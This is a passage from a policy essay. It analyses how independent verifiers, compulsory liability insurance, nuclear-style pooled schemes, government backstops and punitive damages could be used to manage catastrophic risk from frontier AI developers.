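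The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO demand unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems, so it aims for at least the second level, at which auditors work from direct evidence. But the levels meant to catch deliberate concealment cannot yet be achieved, so even a diligent IVO with all the rights in the bill might miss a fraud like the one at the implant maker PIP.

Some developers have already given evaluators access without a law requiring it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

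OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Redactions are reasonable when a report contains trade secrets or would help an attacker, but it matters who decides what to remove. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could read the full report and review a redaction that it or a state attorney general considered too broad. Under the voluntary agreements, the company being evaluated has much more control. Delays can also matter, because a warning published two months after a model's release is too late for a customer or insurer that had to decide on release day.

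Anthropic has proposed that the law require outside evaluation too. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes Anthropic's suggested rules, under which evaluators would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to publish, including any concerns about how the developer treated them. METR's terms seem close to these rules, but those of Anthropic's other evaluators fall short of them.

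### Weil's compulsory insurance

Weil would keep licensed private verifiers but make them insurers, and would require frontier developers to buy liability cover from them. The insurers would write safety rules into their policies. They could base the price on things they can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results and how widely the developer offers it.

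The government would set the minimum amount of cover for different circumstances and continue to supervise insurers' finances and conduct. Weil argues that neither task requires expert judgment about which models are safe.

Because an insurer has no money at stake above the policy limit, Weil would also require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. These rules are meant to keep insurers honest even when the premium doesn't reflect the risk. Weil would leave the most extreme risks to public oversight as well.

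#### Problems with the design

Setting the minimum insurance cover is harder than Weil suggests. Insurers with more money at stake will pay for better tests, so the minimum largely determines how hard they look for serious faults. To choose between $50 million and $2 billion, a legislature needs some idea of how much damage AI models could do, though it does not need to test them.

Liability for false assessments would work well against fraud but less well against honest overoptimism. A court could punish an insurer for inventing test results or hiding a fault its testers had found, but it would have much more trouble punishing one that honestly relied on a weak test. If an insurer put the yearly chance of a major accident at 1 per cent and the accident happened, that would not prove the estimate wrong, because unlikely events do sometimes happen.

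Requiring disclosure would also give insurers less reason to pay for good tests. If an insurer pays $400,000 for a test and then has to publish what it learned, a competitor can use the results to offer the same developer a cheaper policy. Letting insurers file the assessment confidentially with a regulator would reduce this problem, but the public would learn less. Insurers could also share the cost of a common laboratory, as car insurers do.

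Weil thinks Congress could connect verification to insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed verifiers and has support from both parties. The amendment would have to be substantial. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and an insurer that earns large premiums from AI developers might not qualify. The immunity clause would also have to change, because an insurer with an IVO licence could try to use the current wording to avoid paying for a catastrophe it had insured.

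Insurers may also not want the business. Specialist AI policies now cover at most $25 million to $50 million. Weil replies that insurers have covered other new risks, including satellite launches and hacking, before they had loss records, by charging cautious prices. That is a fair answer for moderate amounts. But if the required minimum is far above what insurers will sell, either developers will have to stop work or the government will have to lower the minimum, and developers would lobby hard to have it lowered.

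### CSIS's combination of verifiers and insurers

CSIS wants governments to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Under its proposal, a developer would hire an IVO, and the insurer would rely on the findings to decide whether to cover the system and at what price. This would address what CSIS considers the most basic problem, that insurers can't see how their customers use AI. Fathom, which promotes the IVO laws, paid for the CSIS paper.

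The combination also needs a standard that insurers trust. CSIS proposes that the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation bring together the groups now writing AI standards to agree on definitions and tests. It also suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for verified systems, or to restore cover they had excluded. This may be the quickest part of the plan to try, because the commissioner already has the power to do it.

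#### The reply to Weil

CSIS accepts that developers might shop around for lenient verifiers, but says that IVO laws differ from the credit-rating system that failed in 2008. It first argues that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas an IVO can lose its licence. The contrast is broadly right but slightly overstated, since Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission some power over the agencies in 2006.

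The threat of losing its licence deters an IVO more if it has more clients. Suppose that each client is worth the same, and that reporting a serious fault carries a 30 per cent chance of losing the client concerned. An IVO with only one client is better off hiding the fault unless doing so carries more than a 30 per cent chance of losing its licence. For an IVO with five clients, the threshold is only 6 per cent, because it would lose all five along with its licence. Few companies are big enough to count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act, so an IVO may have only one or two such clients. Licensing would work better if IVOs also had plenty of other business to protect.

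CSIS also notes that Connecticut and Ohio would bar an IVO's staff from owning shares in the companies they verify or working for them. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the main temptation, which is to go easy on a client to keep its business. Arthur Andersen had reason to keep Enron as a client whether or not it owned Enron shares. California's ban on fees that depend on the result has the same limitation, because a dissatisfied client can pay in full and hire another verifier the next year.

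The third point is the strongest. An insurer that relies on an IVO still has its own money at risk, so it has a reason to reject a careless one. Fire insurers helped keep Underwriters Laboratories strict in much this way, long after they had stopped paying for it. For common kinds of claim, AI insurers could compare the losses on systems that different IVOs had passed, and charge more to insure systems passed by lenient IVOs. But they could also accept an official certificate without checking the basis for it, as aviation insurers appear to have done with the Boeing 737 MAX.

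#### When a certificate blocks claims

The legal rewards in some IVO laws could undermine this check. In the earlier example of a faulty agent, the insurer expected to pay $16,000 a year because victims had an 80 per cent chance of winning in court. If a presumption like Ohio's cut that chance to 10 per cent, the insurer would expect to pay only $2,000 a year, even though the system was no safer.

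That insurer would want all its customers to get a certificate, but would have little reason to care whether the IVO had been thorough. Ohio's presumption fails if the developer misled the IVO, but not if the IVO was just careless. So the stronger the protection a certificate gives in court, the less an insurer loses when the certificate is wrong.

California's final law avoids most of this problem because an audit is only one piece of evidence. An insurer there would gain from a certificate mainly if verified systems caused less harm. Without the liability shield, SB 813 fits better with insurance than the original bill would have, though Fathom's supporters may regard the loss of the shield as a defeat. Developers also have less reason to volunteer for verification, so California's IVOs will need insurers or large customers to ask for their work.

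#### Getting the findings to insurers

None of the texts gives insurers a right to see what verifiers find. Under SB 813, IVOs must send California annual reports, but these describe the IVOs' methods, not their findings about particular systems. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the client. Under the FRONTIER Act, a redacted report would be published, but it might leave out the security weaknesses an insurer most needs to know about.

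An insurer can still ask for the full report before it agrees to cover a developer. A start-up whose customers demand proof of insurance would probably provide the report. A very large developer that insures itself could refuse, unless the law required it to buy cover from another company.

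## Losses too large for private insurers

Even if a law required the largest AI developers to buy insurance, insurers could not pay for every disaster. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a $2 billion policy, so that it and its insurer can lose at most $52 billion together. Weil gives an estimate of $16 trillion for the cost of COVID-19 to the United States. If an adversarial test removed a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster that size, it would save society $160 million in expected losses, but it would save the developer and insurer only $520,000 together.

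### What developers can buy now

No AI developer is known to have a $2 billion policy. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, and specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million. Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement itself and is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements, according to CSIS.

Even this cover might not pay after a catastrophe. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiation and the failure of critical infrastructure, so an AI-assisted attack on a power grid could leave the developer with no cover.

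After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, or $18 million to $30 million for a $300 million policy. The largest single policies in any industry are in the low billions, and Trout doubts that a company can get more than $20 billion by combining several. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer limits in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if they share data and research, but would leave the most extreme risks to specially created institutions.

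### How the nuclear scheme works

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Utilities would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would not sell enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped a reactor owner's liability to the public at $560 million per accident. Private insurers covered the first $60 million and the government covered the rest (Wood, 1981, *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*).

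Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share. The table gives the present amounts from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors.)

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay per accident |
|---|---|---|
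| Site policy | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Shared payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $750 million |
| Anything more | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

If a reactor accident did $5 billion of damage, the site's insurers would pay $500 million and reactor owners would share the other $4.5 billion, or about $47 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe nearly $950 million even if its reactors were perfectly safe. Owners don't have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so victims might wait two years for the full amount.

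The owners have never had to make these shared payments. The most expensive American accident, the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, cost the insurers about $71 million, roughly half of what the site's cover could have paid. Adjusters handled the first claims quickly, advancing living expenses to evacuated families and asking them to return what they did not spend. Families returned several thousand dollars.

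After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so insurers have less to gain from paying lawyers to fight victims' claims.

Critics call the limit on liability a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, American owners and insurers would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar disaster, even if each reactor counted as a separate accident.

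The rules require even less of small reactors. A plant with six of NuScale's 77-megawatt reactors would need at most $74 million of liability insurance and would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. The government would pay for damage above the policy, up to a total of $560 million. An AI law that covered only the largest developers could similarly let a small company with a dangerous model pay very little.

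### Inspectors from three organisations

Only one pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), sells the site policies. A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover, or 0.2 per cent of the limit. The price Trout expects for AI catastrophe cover is at least 27 times as high as a share of its limit.

The pool has not become much more willing to take on risk as it has gained experience. Its first policies, in 1957, had a limit of $60 million, according to American Nuclear Insurers. That is roughly $690 million in today's money, so the real limit has fallen. But Trout notes that the insurers now keep more of the risk themselves instead of passing it to reinsurers.

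Engineers from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an insurance pool, visit nuclear plants to assess the risk and recommend improvements. ANI's *Engineering for Safety* describes these inspections as a supplement to those by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the industry's own inspection body. The ANI engineers' findings go into an "engineering rating factor", which can add a surcharge to the plant's basic premium. The premium also depends on the plant's size and location, because the same accident would injure more people near a city.

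The surcharge is unlikely to change a plant's behaviour by itself, and the engineers' advice may matter more. If, for example, a badly run plant paid 20 per cent more than the average premium, it would pay an extra $220,000 a year. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells that much electricity in less than six hours.

A mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures against damage to the plant itself. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring insurance for cleaning up a damaged site. The required coverage is now at least $1.06 billion, and only NEIL currently sells it. The credit-rating agency AM Best reports that NEIL has its own loss-prevention engineers and can charge each member ten times its yearly premium after a large loss, though it has never done so. Members must have a good credit rating or put up collateral so that they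 can pay this charge.

Utilities also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. It sends experienced staff, some on loan from other utilities, to inspect its members' plants. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, utilities supported INPO because they recognised that one company's conduct affects them all. INPO's Jeff Place warns in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that a serious event at a newcomer's plant would cause trouble for the whole industry.

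### Whether insurers judged the danger better than the government

In a 2026 essay, Trout uses nuclear power to argue that insurers can price disasters they have hardly ever seen. Insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), while a 1975 government study estimated one in 20,000. Later experience was closer to the insurers' figure. Trout says their pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s".

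But Paul Chernick and colleagues, in a report for the NRC, calculated the 1-in-400 figure from premiums charged in 1981, two years after Three Mile Island. The average liability premium was $380,000 a year. After expenses and small claims, about $263,000 of that was for major accidents. They assumed that a major accident would cost the insurers $73 million to $93 million. Dividing $263,000 by that cost gives a yearly chance of between 1 in 277 and 1 in 353. After allowing for investment income and refunds, and looking at property insurance too, they settled on roughly 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

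By then, America's larger reactors of the standard type had run for 416 reactor-years and had one accident that permanently closed a reactor. Dividing one accident by 416 reactor-years gives almost the same estimate as the insurers'. The two estimates also describe different events, because Chernick and colleagues looked at accidents that permanently close a reactor, while the government's figure was for core melts.

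Premiums from before the accident are a fairer test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, used them to estimate a 1-in-1,700 yearly chance of an accident causing at least $40 million of off-site damage. For a smaller accident like Three Mile Island, which led to $25 million in damage settlements, Wood calculates a yearly chance of 1 in 1,060 from the premiums and 1 in 33,000 from the government study. Such an accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so the insurers were wrong by a factor of about 2 and the government by a factor of 66.

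Trout is probably right that the insurers did better, but one accident is not much evidence. Denenberg's figure may not reflect what insurers thought about reactors. It comes from a price of $1,000 per $1 million of cover, which the pool's manager said was the least any insurer would accept for tying up its money. The insurers also refused to cover more than $95 million at the time, so their prices give no information about disasters costing billions.

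### Who made reactors safer

According to Trout, serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". The insurers' contribution is hard to check because all the large reactors have the same liability insurers, regulator and industry inspectors, so there are no uninsured reactors to compare them with.

The NRC probably deserves more of the credit. After Three Mile Island it ordered changes to equipment, control rooms, staff training and emergency plans, and it can close a plant that does not comply. In 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without much effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives soon left. Pressure from other utilities seems to have worked much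 better after the regulator acted.

Trout reports that ANI's ratings agree fairly well with the NRC's reports and INPO's safety index. This suggests that insurers can recognise a badly run plant, but not that they improve how it is run. Insurers' engineers may well have prevented some accidents, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### A mutual for frontier AI developers

Trout proposes a compulsory insurance law that covers only certain catastrophes and applies only to the few frontier developers. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policy could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, harm from biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or failures that spread through many AI agents at once. The insurer would need a strong credit rating and could not be a captive.

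Trout thinks a broader law requiring about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm would achieve much less. Large developers would use their captives (insurers they own), and other insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, or make little effort to study them.

Ordinary insurers probably would not sell $2 billion of cover, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. The mutual would return surplus premiums to its members, pay for safety research they could all use, and borrow engineers from them. If developers refused, the government could make insurance companies create a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), though the pool would probably charge more than the mutual.

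A mutual insurer for AI developers would have few members, which is a serious weakness. Suppose five developers join and each pays 8 per cent of a $2 billion limit, or $160 million a year. The mutual would collect $800 million a year, so it would need two and a half years without claims or expenses to save enough for one full loss. If the loss came in the first month, the mutual would need reinsurance or large extra payments from its members. The members might be short of money then, because an AI disaster could lead governments to restrict all of them and frighten their investors.

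AI developers would also find it harder to inspect one another than utilities did. Most utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by letting another company's engineers inspect their plants. An engineer on loan from a competing AI developer might learn how an unreleased model was trained, and the competitor would gain if the inspection delayed the model's release. The mutual could hire permanent inspectors instead, but it would have to compete with its own members for people with the right skills.

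Existing members could also use strict conditions to keep out a new competitor. Trout notes that American law exempts insurers from many competition rules but not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. It might still be hard to prove that a demanding safety test was meant to keep a competitor out.

### Making developers share the bill

Weil also suggests copying Price-Anderson's shared payments by making every frontier developer pay part of the cost if one of them causes a catastrophe. If a developer with $50 billion in assets did $200 billion of damage and four competitors split the remaining $150 billion equally, each would owe $37.5 billion, so developers would have a strong reason to worry about each other's safety.

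The developer that caused the disaster would still lose only $50 billion. Sharing the bill would make it more careful only if its competitors could see what it was doing and force it to change. Without something like INPO, the competitors would be paying for a danger they could not control. A bill of $37.5 billion could also bankrupt a careful company. Price-Anderson avoids this by limiting the payment for each reactor, but a low limit for AI would leave much of the damage uncompensated.

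### A government backstop

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, according to Trout. Some large building projects stopped because lenders required insurance that developers could not buy.

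Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing very large losses. Under rules in force since 2020, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $1.2 billion in losses would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million altogether. The programme covers losses only up to $100 billion a year.

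CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for AI, with layers like Price-Anderson's, and introduce it in stages. One argument for preparing early is that insurers could make a disaster worse by suddenly withdrawing coverage. Trout and colleagues warn that $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers pulled out.

A backstop would help victims and keep insurance available, but it could weaken the incentive to test. In the example, the insurer pays only 20 cents of each dollar above the first $200 million, so it gains only a fifth as much from preventing those losses. This matters more for AI than for terrorism, because an AI developer can do a great deal to make its model safer, while the owner of an office building can do little to stop a terrorist attack.

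The terrorism programme also charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout proposes that the government charge for an AI backstop according to risk, so that more dangerous developers pay more. The government would then have to judge which developers are dangerous, a task that insurers were supposed to take over. Trout and colleagues also suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These would spread the loss more widely, though the investors might know even less than insurers about how to prevent it.

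### Punitive damages for near misses

A backstop is no use if a disaster kills the people it was meant to compensate or leaves no working courts. Weil therefore wants courts to act earlier by awarding punitive damages when a developer causes a small harm that could easily have become a catastrophe.

Suppose a careless practice has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $50 billion in assets expects to lose only $5 million a year. If the practice also has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing a near miss, damages of about $20 billion per near miss, an enormous penalty but one the developer could pay, would raise its expected loss to match the expected harm.

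The court would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If it put that chance at 1 in 100,000 per year, the right award would be about $2 billion. Experts could easily disagree about the chance by enough to change the award substantially.

American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would usually limit them to about $90 million for a near miss that did $10 million of harm. But in 1993 the Court upheld a much larger multiple, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage than it did. Weil's plan might therefore survive, but awards in the billions would certainly be challenged in court.

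The penalty would also give developers a strong incentive to hide near misses. Aviation rules instead protect pilots who report their mistakes. A law could weaken that incentive by lowering the damages for developers that report promptly.

### Whether ordinary precautions also prevent catastrophes

Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to illustrate the claim that precautions against ordinary losses also reduce extreme risks. In Weil's account, the breach revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, which the most serious scenarios would also involve.

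The example supports Weil on containment. If a developer has to pay for a breach like this, its liability insurer has a reason to demand a repair before something worse happens. But a single case cannot show how many dangers come with such a warning.

Nuclear insurers also tended to focus their inspections on risks they expected to produce claims. *Role of American Nuclear Insurers in reducing occupational radiation exposure* explains that ANI's engineers examined how plants protected workers from radiation because claims over routine exposure were becoming a more realistic source of losses. A plant that keeps good radiation records is probably better run in other ways, but better control of workers' exposure would hardly have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, which began when a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening.

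Even where the same precaution reduces both kinds of loss, an insurer may not require enough of it. In an invented example, a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of a containment breach costing $50 million. Basic containment costs $1 million a year and cuts the chance to 4 per cent. This reduces the insurer's expected losses by $3 million a year, so the insurer requires it. A second layer costs $20 million a year and cuts the chance to 1 per cent, but this reduces expected losses by only another $1.5 million, so the insurer does not require it.

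Suppose that one breach in 1,000 would cause a $1 trillion disaster. The second layer would then prevent $30 million of expected harm a year on top of the ordinary losses, so society should want it. But under a policy with a $2 billion limit, it would save the insurer only about an extra $60,000 a year in expected claims, so a regulator would have to require it.
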